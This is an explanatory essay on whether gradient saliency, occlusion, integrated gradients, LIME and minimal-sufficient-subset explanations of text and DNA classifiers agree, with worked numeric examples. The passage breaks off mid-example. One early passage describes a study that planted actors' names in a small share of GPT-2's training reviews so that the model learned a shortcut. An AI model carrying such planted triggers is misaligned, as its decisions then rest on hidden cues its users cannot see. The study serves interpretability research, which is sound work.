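# Do saliency maps, occlusion and minimal-subset explanations of sequence classifiers agree on what matters?

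## What does it mean to say that a word mattered to a classifier?

A sequence classifier is a model that maps an ordered string of tokens to a label or a score. The tokens may be the words of a film review, labelled "positive" or "negative", or the bases of a stretch of DNA, labelled by whether a certain protein binds there. Most such classifiers today are neural networks, and a person can't tell why an input got its label by reading the network's weights, which can number in the hundreds of millions. Explanation methods try to show which parts of the input mattered. Many produce an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each token contributed to the prediction. Others pick out a small set of tokens. The user typically sees either kind of result as coloured highlights over the text.

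Different methods often score the same words differently. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four common methods to explain a single prediction by BERT, a language network they had trained to label sentences from film reviews by sentiment. Gradient size, which measures how steeply the output changes as a token's numerical representation changes, gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. Gradient times input, a related method, gave it the lowest. So did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly masked copies of the text. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one, scored it somewhere in the middle. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the classifier relies on names.

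Some of the spread comes from how the methods score tokens. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the software behind these highlights, describes the gradient-size method as yielding only positive scores and the other three as yielding signed ones. The lowest signed score in a sentence may therefore belong to a token that pushes hard against the predicted label, in which case the classifier would still be relying on a name. LIME's ranking of "eastwood" as lowest is also less certain than it looks. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a blog post about the same example, lists the word as mid-range for LIME. The post also shows that LIME's highlights can shift noticeably depending on which token replaces masked words, so a different replacement token or random sample may explain the difference.

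The developer's worry is reasonable. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, to classify film reviews after planting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers swapped in the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" one. The model had learned a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the label but isn't what the task is about. Shortcuts also arise without planting. Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

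### From tokens to a probability

To turn text into numbers that a network can process, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which for BERT are words or pieces of words. A table then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector whose values the network learned in training. A DNA model can use a simpler encoding, with four numbers per base and a single 1 marking which base it is. The network uses these vectors to compute a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any real number, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes and a single logit f, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

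Explanations of the logit and of the probability can differ a lot. Suppose that removing a word lowers the logit by 2. If the logit was 1, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27 and the label flips. If the logit was 6, the probability only drops from 0.998 to 0.982, so the word seems to matter very little when judged by probability.

Three network designs recur in this literature. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the tokens in order and updates a memory at each one. A convolutional network slides pattern detectors along the sequence, each covering a few neighbouring tokens. A transformer, the design of BERT and GPT-2, updates each token's vector with information from other positions, weighted by a mechanism called attention.

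### Three things "mattered" can mean

With gradient saliency, a token matters if a small change to it would affect the output. With occlusion, it matters if removing it would affect the output. With minimal sufficient subsets, a group of tokens matters if those tokens alone are enough to produce the decision.

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) reports that people commonly read a heat map causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring token to alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scoring one. Gradients fit that reading only loosely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that a gradient measures sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, whereas the person asking usually cares about deleting the word or replacing it with another. The gradient is a good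 guide to the effect of these larger changes if the network is close to linear over that distance, but someone given a trained network may have no way to tell whether it is.

Necessity and sufficiency can also rank features differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examined explanations in which large language models cited three features of the input, and ranked those features once by how necessary each was to the output and once by how sufficient. The average rank correlation between the two orderings ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.35 on a task of recommending an advisor, and from 0.38 to 0.87 on a prompt-monitoring task. A correlation over three items is a coarse measure, but figures as low as 0.18 are hard to reconcile with the idea that the two rankings measure one underlying "importance".

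A classifier's decision can also depend on the absence of a word. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes a data set in which every text of one class contains the first name "John" and no text of the other class does. A model can learn this task perfectly, but the evidence for the second class is that "John" is missing, and a method that scores only the words present cannot show this.

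### Taking a token away

Occlusion and minimal sufficient subsets both depend on running the network with some tokens missing, but an ordinary network has no setting for "missing". Every position holds a vector. Deleting a token shortens the text and makes the words on either side neighbours. The usual alternative is to mask the token, which means keeping its position and putting a stand-in there, called the baseline. Whoever runs the method has to choose the baseline. Common choices for text are a vector of zeros, the average embedding, the token for unknown words, and the mask token from BERT's original training.

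A related difficulty is that a token can't be changed gradually, because it is either present or absent. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) observes that multiplying a token by 0.25 has no meaning. Its embedding can be multiplied by 0.25, which shrinks the vector and keeps its direction. Methods that need small or partial changes therefore work on embeddings, at points that generally don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

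Every baseline depends on an assumption about what missing information looks like. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reduce the matter to the question "Compared to what?" and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced sufficient input subsets (SIS), a method for finding small sets of tokens that are enough on their own for the classifier to reach the same decision. They consider a baseline good if it would not itself lead to a noteworthy decision. They chose the average value because they found that masking with zeros disturbed predictions more.

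The average embedding is not a safe default, though. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested fillers on models that generate answers from text, images, audio and video. Replacing a random text passage with copies of the average embedding lowered log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was replaced, compared with 0.03 for blank tokens. A loss of 1.70 nats cuts a token's probability to less than a fifth, while a loss of 0.03 cuts it by about 3%. A test with the average embedding would therefore have measured the damage done by the filler and hardly any of what the passage contributed. On audio and video the two fillers gave nearly the same results, which suggests that a baseline has to be checked for each model and each kind of input.

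Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem to standard training objectives, which don't require a model to respond sensibly to a missing token. The model's output on masked text is therefore extrapolation. BERT is a partial exception because its original training included the mask token, but Bastings and colleagues note that later training on a specific task, such as sentiment, does not use that token.

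### Faithful, or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper argues that choosing the explanation that makes most sense confuses the two. In the film review, a map that highlights the adjectives and skips "eastwood" would strike most readers as sensible, but if the classifier relies on names, that map hides the fault the developer is looking for.

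In their own example, which has higher stakes, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case, because the judge will trust it when they shouldn't.

Users doing better work with the explanations also doesn't show that the explanations identify what mattered to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to which tokens the model used. The case is artificial, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users in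 the same way. Usefulness is therefore a separate quality, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats it as one, calling it utility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to asking whether a method is faithful, yes or no, and call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". An explanation approximates what the model did, so it loses information and will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. A determined critic can find such an input for any method, and at the time of their paper critics were doing so for one method after another. Each of these refutations may be correct, but together they do not help users choose a method. Users need to know how often and how badly a method fails, perhaps for a given model and task or a given region of inputs.

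The argument seems right, but it shows only that failures exist. It doesn't show how often they occur, which a graded notion would have to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg left developing that measure as a challenge for the field. The graded view has lasted, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it explicitly.

A later definition by Madsen and colleagues suggests one way to grade faithfulness. They choose a family of interventions, such as replacing a token with the mask token, and compare the change in the logit that the attribution scores predict with the change that actually occurs. The attribution is faithful within a tolerance ξ if |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ for interventions in that family, provided that training covered inputs of that kind. A smaller ξ is a stricter standard. Because faithfulness is defined relative to a family of interventions,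 the same map could accurately predict the effects of tiny changes to the embeddings but be useless for predicting the effects of deletions.

Grading an explanation also requires agreement on a criterion, and there are several. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three established criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that criteria can disagree without being bad measurements, because "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons test the claim and how to combine the results, and different uses can justify different choices. If they are right, the developer with the film review has to decide what she is asking about "eastwood" before anyone can grade the four answers.

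### Why nobody has the answer key

A classifier's predictions are easy to check against the correct labels in the test data, but no data set records which tokens a particular network used. People collected the data before the network existed, and training rewards correct labels without recording how the network reaches them. Anyone can inspect every weight and repeat the computation step by step, but this reproduces the logit without listing the reasons for it.

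When annotators underline the words that justify a label, they show what a person would have relied on, so an explanation that matches the underlining may not reflect what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need explanations. They add that explanations must also work for wrong predictions, where a human justification of the correct label is irrelevant. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, also object that a fixed answer key for each input stays the same whichever model is being examined. A network that relies on adjectives and one that relies on actors' names would therefore be graded against the same key.

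Even a model simple enough to read directly provides only a limited ground truth for testing explanations. For a linear model with two features, y = β₀ + 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂, researchers often treat the coefficients (0.7, 0.3) as the true importances. Rawal and colleagues object that these values are the same for every input, although the explanations being tested are meant to describe individual inputs. The usual scoring rules also compare only ranks and signs, so they give full marks to any explanation that assigns both features positive scores and X₁ the larger one. The same explanation would get full marks if the coefficients were (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98).

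Researchers have tried other substitutes for the missing answer key, including gradients, changes in predicted probability and simpler surrogate models. Bastings and colleagues report that these led to conflicting recommendations about which method to use. They instead add artificial tokens that determine the label, then confirm that the trained model depends on them. This provides an answer key for the added tokens but not for "eastwood" in an ordinary review, where the developer still has four scores and nothing to check them against.

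## How do gradients and occlusion score each token?

Three of the developer's four scores for "eastwood" (gradient size, gradient times input and integrated gradients) use the slopes of the network's output with respect to its token embeddings. They differ in where they measure the slopes and how they turn them into a score. The fourth, LIME, uses no slopes and is closer to occlusion, because both methods run the network again on text with words missing.

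### The slope at the input

Write xᵢ for the embedding of token i, a vector of d numbers, and f(x) for the logit of the class that needs explaining. Gradient saliency starts with a forward pass, which runs the text through the network and gives f(x). A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back to the embeddings, and gives the derivative of f with respect to every number in every embedding. The derivatives for token i form a vector as long as the embedding itself:

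gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) adapted this technique from computer vision to word embeddings and justified it with a linear approximation. If each embedding xᵢ moves by a small vector δᵢ, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ

where the dot stands for the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add up the products). A derivative of large size marks a dimension of the embedding to which the logit is sensitive.

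Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, objected that treating the decision score as a linear combination of the inputs is too strong an assumption. The linear approximation is safe for very small changes to the input, but deleting or replacing a word is a much larger change.

### One number per token

A heat map needs one number per token, but in the standard BERT each gᵢ has 768 entries. According to Bastings and colleagues, researchers have variously used the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and the plain mean. Gradient × input uses the dot product of gᵢ with the embedding. The choice can reorder the tokens completely, as this example with invented two-dimensional embeddings shows:

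| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eastwood | (3, 0) | (−1, 2) | 3.0 | 3.00 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| gripping | (2, −2) | (1, 0) | 4.0 | 2.83 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| film | (1.6, 1.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.2 | 2.26 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

All four columns come from one backward pass through one model, but "Eastwood" ranks first by L2 norm and last by both L1 norm and dot product. The mean ranks "film" first and gives "gripping" a score of zero.

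The linear approximation shows what each score measures. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the logit can change as the token's embedding moves in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when each coordinate can move independently by up to the same amount, so it favours tokens whose sensitivity is spread over many dimensions. The mean is proportional to the effect of raising all coordinates equally. That direction has no particular meaning in an embedding space, and positive and negative derivatives cancel along it, as they do for "gripping". The dot product approximates how the logit changes as the embedding shrinks towards zero.

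*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses the squared L2 norm, which ranks tokens exactly as the L2 norm does. Similarly, the mean of the absolute values ranks tokens as the L1 norm does, but the mean of the signed values can rank them differently. When shortcuts were planted in BERT's training data, the signed mean missed more than half of the shortcut tokens, which the L1 and L2 norms almost always found.

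### Multiplying by the input

Gradient × input gives token i the score

gᵢ·xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate comes from setting δᵢ = −xᵢ in the linear approximation. Unlike a gradient norm, which measures sensitivity and is never negative, gradient × input estimates a contribution, which can count for or against the class. The method also implicitly compares the input with a baseline of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

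*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the first investment contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000. Both rankings are correct, the first for deciding where to put more money and the second for explaining where the capital came from.

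Gradient saliency can give every word in a review the same score. This happens when a classifier averages its T token embeddings and applies a weight vector w, so that f(x) = c + w·(x₁ + … + x_T)/T, with c a constant. The gradient for every token is then w/T, so the scores are equal whichever norm the user picks. Gradient × input gives token i the score w·xᵢ/T, which separates "superb" from "the".

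In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defend using a zero embedding for comparison, even though no word has one. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so the less important a word is, the closer its vector should be to zero. This seems reasonable for embeddings that a network learned along with the task. I expect it to be less convincing for BERT, whose embeddings mostly come from earlier training on other text with a different objective.

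### Why a confident model can have flat slopes

Networks often saturate, meaning that beyond some point more evidence barely changes the output and the gradient is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, although x is the only input and accounts for the whole output. In a film review, "superb" may saturate some unit in the network, so that small changes to the word's embedding have no effect. The word then gets a score near zero even though it led to the model's prediction.

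Part of this problem comes from the last step, in which the network converts its logit into a probability. For two classes, the chain rule gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)·∂f/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.197 at a logit of 1 and 0.0025 at a logit of 6, so the same logit gradient produces scores about 80 times smaller in the review that the model classifies more confidently. The factor is the same for every token in a review, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it makes comparisons between reviews misleading. Using the gradient of the logit instead of the probability removes this effect.

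Saturation inside the network is a more serious problem because it can flatten the response to one word but not to its neighbour. This changes how the words rank, and switching to logits does not fix it.

### Averaging slopes along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope at many points between a baseline input b and the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

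The integral is an average of gradients as α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real text). In practice the computation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline vector for each token, such as zeros or the embedding of the mask token.
2. Build m intermediate inputs at equal intervals on the straight line from the baseline to the text. All tokens move together, so halfway along every embedding is half baseline and half word.
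3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each intermediate input, and average the m gradients for each token.
4. Take the dot product of each average with xᵢ − bᵢ.

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

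The scores add up to f(x) − f(b) if the integral is exact. This property, called completeness, provides a check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(b), and they recommend adding steps if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for an LSTM translation system, which was highly nonlinear. Sarpong and Commey note that with a zero baseline and a single step, taken at the real input, the method reduces to gradient × input.

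Attributions can sum to the correct total but divide it among the tokens differently depending on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. From a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. For text, switching the baseline from the zero vector to the mask token changes the starting output and every intermediate point. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero, so that users can read the attributions as a breakdown of the prediction and ignore the baseline.

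They applied the method to a network trained to predict what type of answer a question calls for, attributing its predictions to the words in the question. Most highlights were sensible, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, "charles" was highlighted as a trigger for a yes/no answer. That looks like a shortcut of the "eastwood" kind, which a developer might hope to find with this method. Removing the name would test this directly.

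### Taking one token out

Occlusion runs that test for every token. It computes f(x) on the full text, replaces one token with a baseline b, runs the network again and records the difference:

oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by b)

A positive score means that the logit fell without the token, and a negative score means that it rose. Occlusion uses no derivative, so it can still give a nonzero score where the slope at the input is flat. In the one-variable example, replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the occlusion score is 1.

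Li and colleagues applied an early version of occlusion to sentiment classifiers. They measured the loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, and scored each word by the relative increase in L after erasing it. Negative scores helped them find errors. For example, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" is labeled negative. Erasing "revelatory" cut the loss of a bidirectional LSTM (one that reads the text in both directions) by 90%, giving the word a score of −0.90. The model had apparently taken praise for one performance as praise for the film.

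The scale affects how such scores compare across texts. As the earlier example showed, a drop of 2 in the logit changes the probability far more from a starting logit of 1 than from 6. The relative increase in loss, however, is smaller from 1 (3.2) than from 6 (6.3). Someone averaging over reviews to find a model's most influential words could therefore get different lists from the same runs, depending on the scale.

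In one comparison by Li and colleagues, "masterpiece" scored 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, 32 in a one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. They suggest that the LSTM's gates, which control what enters its memory, help it focus on sentiment words. That may be so, but each score is divided by the model's original loss, which is smaller when the model starts out more confident. This alone would inflate a more confident model's scores.

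If the model has two classes and a single logit, all three scales rank the tokens within a review identically, because each score rises as the logit after removal falls. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, removing a word might leave the predicted class's logit unchanged but raise another class's, so the probability drops while the logit difference is zero. The probability difference includes evidence against the other classes, which the logit difference leaves out.

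### What to put in the gap

The occlusion score oᵢ depends on whether the token is deleted or replaced with one of the usual text baselines, and on which baseline is used, because each choice gives the network a different input.

A zero vector is the simplest baseline, and gradient × input uses it implicitly. But it doesn't leave the position empty in BERT, because BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding. The average embedding avoids the special status of zero, but it carries the average word's evidence, so the score measures the token relative to that average.

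BERT learned to treat its mask token as a cue to predict a missing word, so masking a word is not quite the same as giving the model no information. Bastings and colleagues note that training on the task can include the unknown-word token, which replaces unfamiliar words and, with word dropout, randomly chosen ones. They suspect this is why LIME mostly worked better with the unknown-word token than with the mask token.

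Deleting a token, which seems the most natural option, also moves every later token forward by one position. It can change the meaning of the score even in a very simple model. If three words contribute 4, 1 and 1 in the earlier classifier that averages its embeddings, the average is 2. Replacing one of the weaker words with a zero vector lowers the average to 5/3, so the word gets a score of ⅓. Deleting it raises the average to 2.5, so the same word gets −½. The word supports the positive label, but its deletion score is negative because it does so less than the other words do on average. Arras and colleagues left deletion out of their comparison because it had done worse than zeroing in an earlier experiment on grammatical agreement.

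In DNA, unlike in text, a researcher can try every possible substitute at each position and record the effect on the output. There are only three other bases to try, and every altered sequence is still made of real bases. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this technique, called in-silico mutagenesis. Their own method needs a whole reference sequence, and they got sensible results both with the background frequencies of the four bases and with averages over shuffled copies of the original sequence.

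### Single tokens, spans and cost

Occlusion can remove several tokens at once. This is sometimes necessary because if a tokenizer splits a name into pieces, removing one piece leaves a fragment that may still identify the name. A phrase such as "3 out of 10" also works as a unit. The score for a set of tokens S is f(x) minus the output with all of S replaced. In a nonlinear model, this score need not equal the sum of the single-token scores.

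Gradients and occlusion can both give a score of zero to inputs that together produce the whole output, as Shrikumar and colleagues' example of saturation shows. Their small network has two inputs and outputs min(1, x₁ + x₂) when neither is negative. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both at zero. The gradients are also zero. Setting both inputs to 0 reduces the output to 0. A classifier could respond in the same way to a review that contains "superb" and "wonderful", and a developer who occluded one word at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Occluding longer spans can reveal such redundancy, but a 200-token review has 20,100 contiguous spans, and the two words may not be next to each other.

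Ancona and colleagues saw a similar dependence on size in images, where the occlusion map centred on the main subject only when they used larger patches. There is no obviously correct size for text either. Scores for words are easier to read than scores for word pieces, and sentences take less computation to test, but each choice hides differences within the unit being removed.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A gradient requires one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Occlusion requires one forward pass on the full text and another for each token, so a 200-token review takes 201. In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, each pass over a text of T tokens takes T steps, so Arras and colleagues estimate that occlusion takes on the order of T² steps and the gradient 2T. Integrated gradients falls in between for long texts, since its number of steps,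 m, does not depend on length. On a 20-token sentence, however, occlusion takes fewer passes than integrated gradients with 100 steps. Occlusion also needs only the model's outputs, whereas gradients require access to the network itself.

### Where gradient × input and occlusion part ways

For a linear model, gradient × input and occlusion with a zero baseline give the same scores. In the model f(x) = c + Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ, the gradient for token i is wᵢ, so gradient × input is wᵢ·xᵢ. Setting xᵢ to zero removes only wᵢ·xᵢ from the sum, so occlusion gives the same score. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives wᵢ·xᵢ, because the slope is the same everywhere on the path. If the baseline is some other vector b, occlusion and integrated gradients both become wᵢ·(xᵢ − b), but gradient × input stays at wᵢ·xᵢ. The plain gradient norm gives different scores even for a linear model, as in the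 earlier example of the two investments.

Ancona and colleagues found a way to write occlusion that shows why the agreement breaks down. The drop from removing token i equals xᵢ multiplied by the average gradient as that token alone fades from full strength to zero:

oᵢ = xᵢ·∫₀¹ ∂f(x with xᵢ replaced by αxᵢ)/∂xᵢ dα

Gradient × input, occlusion and integrated gradients all multiply a token's embedding by a gradient, but they evaluate that gradient at different points. Gradient × input uses the gradient at the original text. Occlusion averages the gradient as one token's embedding shrinks to zero and the others stay fixed, while integrated gradients averages it as all the embeddings shrink to zero together. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the three methods give the same scores.

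Small functions show how far apart the results can be otherwise. All the scores below use a zero baseline, and the middle rows come from Shrikumar and colleagues:

| Function and input | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| max(0, x − 10) at 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
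| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The third function outputs nothing until x passes 10. Just above that threshold the output is only 0.1, but gradient × input multiplies the slope of 1 by the full value of x and gives 10.1. Just below the threshold it gives 0. Gradient × input can therefore overstate a contribution as well as miss one. In the last row, the smaller input determines the output, so the slope with respect to the larger one is zero along the whole path. Removing either input still brings the output to zero, so only occlusion gives both a nonzero score.

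Ancona and colleagues also proved that the equivalence is limited to models that are linear or behave linearly on the task. They studied occlusion and four gradient-based methods, and showed that the scores of any group of features, whatever its size, always add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model meets this condition. All five methods then give the same scores.

To see how real networks compare, they removed random groups of features and measured how well the summed scores correlated with the change in output. A very shallow network trained on film reviews was nearly linear. The methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was close to perfect for almost every group size, which suggests that each word contributed about the same amount regardless of the words around it. An LSTM trained on the same reviews did not behave this way. Across their experiments, occlusion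 was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation declined as the groups grew. They recommend integrated gradients for measuring the combined effects of many features.

These were small networks from 2017, and most experiments used images. The proof still applies to a transformer, but it does not measure how far from linear a given transformer is on a given review.

### Masking many tokens at once

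LIME and Shapley values cover combinations of tokens that single-token occlusion leaves out. LIME fits a linear model to randomly masked copies of the text, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses each token's coefficient as its score. Bastings and colleagues used between 100 and 3,000 copies per text.

The Shapley value, from game theory, starts with a fully masked text and reveals the tokens one at a time. A token's score is the change in output when it appears, averaged over every possible order. Occlusion measures this change only when the token comes last. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", whichever word appears first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, and a 200-token review has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, so software relies on sampling. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, fits a linear model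 as LIME does, but weights the subsets so that the fit would give exact Shapley values if it used all of them.

Two further methods replace the ordinary backward pass with special rules. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards, giving each neuron a share according to its contribution to the next layer. Ancona and colleagues showed that a standard version of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinearity is max(0, z).

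### What current software computes

Developers rarely write these methods themselves. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library with ten attribution methods for Hugging Face language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. Four methods alter the input: occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol, which measures how much of the output's variation under random masking is due to each token. The other six use gradients: saliency, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (which averages over several baselines), and SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad, which summarise gradients over noisy copies of the input. The Captum, Ferret and SHAP libraries can also explain text classifiers.

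Poché and colleagues report that these methods typically need 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which take seconds. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest at least 20 steps for integrated gradients, so with fewer steps it is worth checking that the scores approximately sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline.

By default, the library scores whole words, explains logits because each class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits, and multiplies gradients by the input. A map labelled "saliency" therefore shows gradient × input rather than the plain gradient, unless the developer turns the multiplication off.

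## How is a minimal sufficient subset found?

SIS, the subset method of Carter and colleagues, needs a score f, such as the probability of the predicted class, and a threshold τ that the score must reach for the decision to count. Write f(S) for the score when the tokens in S stay as they are and a mask replaces all the others. The aim is a collection of subsets S₁, …, S_K with no tokens in common that meets three conditions:

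1. Each subset is enough alone: f(S_k) ≥ τ.
2. No smaller part of a subset is enough: f(S′) < τ for every S′ strictly inside S_k.
3. The leftovers are not enough: f(R) < τ, where R holds the tokens outside all the subsets.

Trying every subset is infeasible for a text of normal length, so Carter and colleagues use a greedy search that approximately meets the conditions.

### The search, step by step

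The search has three parts. The first, BackSelect, orders the tokens. It runs the network with each remaining token masked in turn, then permanently masks the token whose removal leaves the highest score. It repeats this until every token is masked. The score depends most on the tokens that are masked last.

FindSIS then starts from the fully masked text and puts tokens back in the reverse of the order they were masked. It stops as soon as the score reaches τ, and the tokens it has put back form a subset.

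SIScollection permanently masks that subset and checks the score of the remaining text. If the score is still at least τ, it runs BackSelect and FindSIS again on what remains. Otherwise it stops and returns the subsets found so far.

Take the review "not bad, superb cast" and an invented classifier. Its score for "positive" is 0.9 if "superb" is present, otherwise 0.8 if both "not" and "bad" are, and otherwise 0.1. With τ = 0.7, and ties going to the leftmost word, BackSelect runs twice:

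| Run | Words left | Score after masking each | Word masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | not, bad, superb, cast | not 0.9, bad 0.9, superb 0.8, cast 0.9 | not |
| 1 | bad, superb, cast | bad 0.9, superb 0.1, cast 0.9 | bad |
| 1 | superb, cast | superb 0.1, cast 0.9 | cast |
| 1 | superb | superb 0.1 | superb |
| 2 | not, bad, cast | not 0.1, bad 0.1, cast 0.8 | cast |
| 2 | not, bad | not 0.1, bad 0.1 | not |
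| 2 | bad | bad 0.1 | bad |

After the first run, FindSIS puts "superb" back. The score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the first subset is {superb}. The other three words still score 0.8 together, so there is a second run. This time FindSIS puts back "bad", which scores 0.1 alone, and then "not", which brings the score to 0.8. The second subset is {not, bad}. Only "cast" remains, and it scores 0.1, so the search ends.

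A search in the other direction, adding the most helpful word at each step, could go wrong here. Once "superb" is removed, "not", "bad" and "cast" each score 0.1 alone, so these scores don't show that "not" and "bad" work as a pair. The search might start with "cast" and end up with all three words. Carter and colleagues chose backward selection because it always tests tokens together with the others that remain, so it handles interactions better.

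For a text of p tokens, BackSelect tests p texts in the first round, p − 1 in the second and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. Finding one subset of a 200-token review therefore takes 20,100 forward passes, about 100 times as many as single-token occlusion. Finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k passes. The passes within a round don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel, but the rounds, about pk in total, must run one after another.

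*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced Batched Gradient SIS, a variant of the search that is fast enough for large images. It uses one backward pass per round to estimate the effect of masking each remaining feature, then masks several at once. At ten tokens a round, the 200-token review would need 20 backward passes per subset. The subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than those from the full search. The variant also has the gradient's problem with saturation.

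One could also rank the tokens once, by occlusion or integrated gradients, and give that order to FindSIS. Carter and colleagues tried this on beer reviews and DNA and got longer subsets than with BackSelect.

### Why the search runs to the end

It may seem wasteful to keep masking tokens after the score has dropped below τ. But the score can recover. Suppose that another classifier treats "slow burn" as mild praise, and "slow" or "burn" by itself as a complaint. For the review "superb slow burn", it gives these scores:

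| Words left | Score |
| --- | --- |
| superb, slow, burn | 0.9 |
| superb, burn | 0.6 |
| superb, slow | 0.5 |
| slow, burn | 0.5 |
| superb | 0.8 |
| slow, or burn | 0.2 |
| none | 0.1 |

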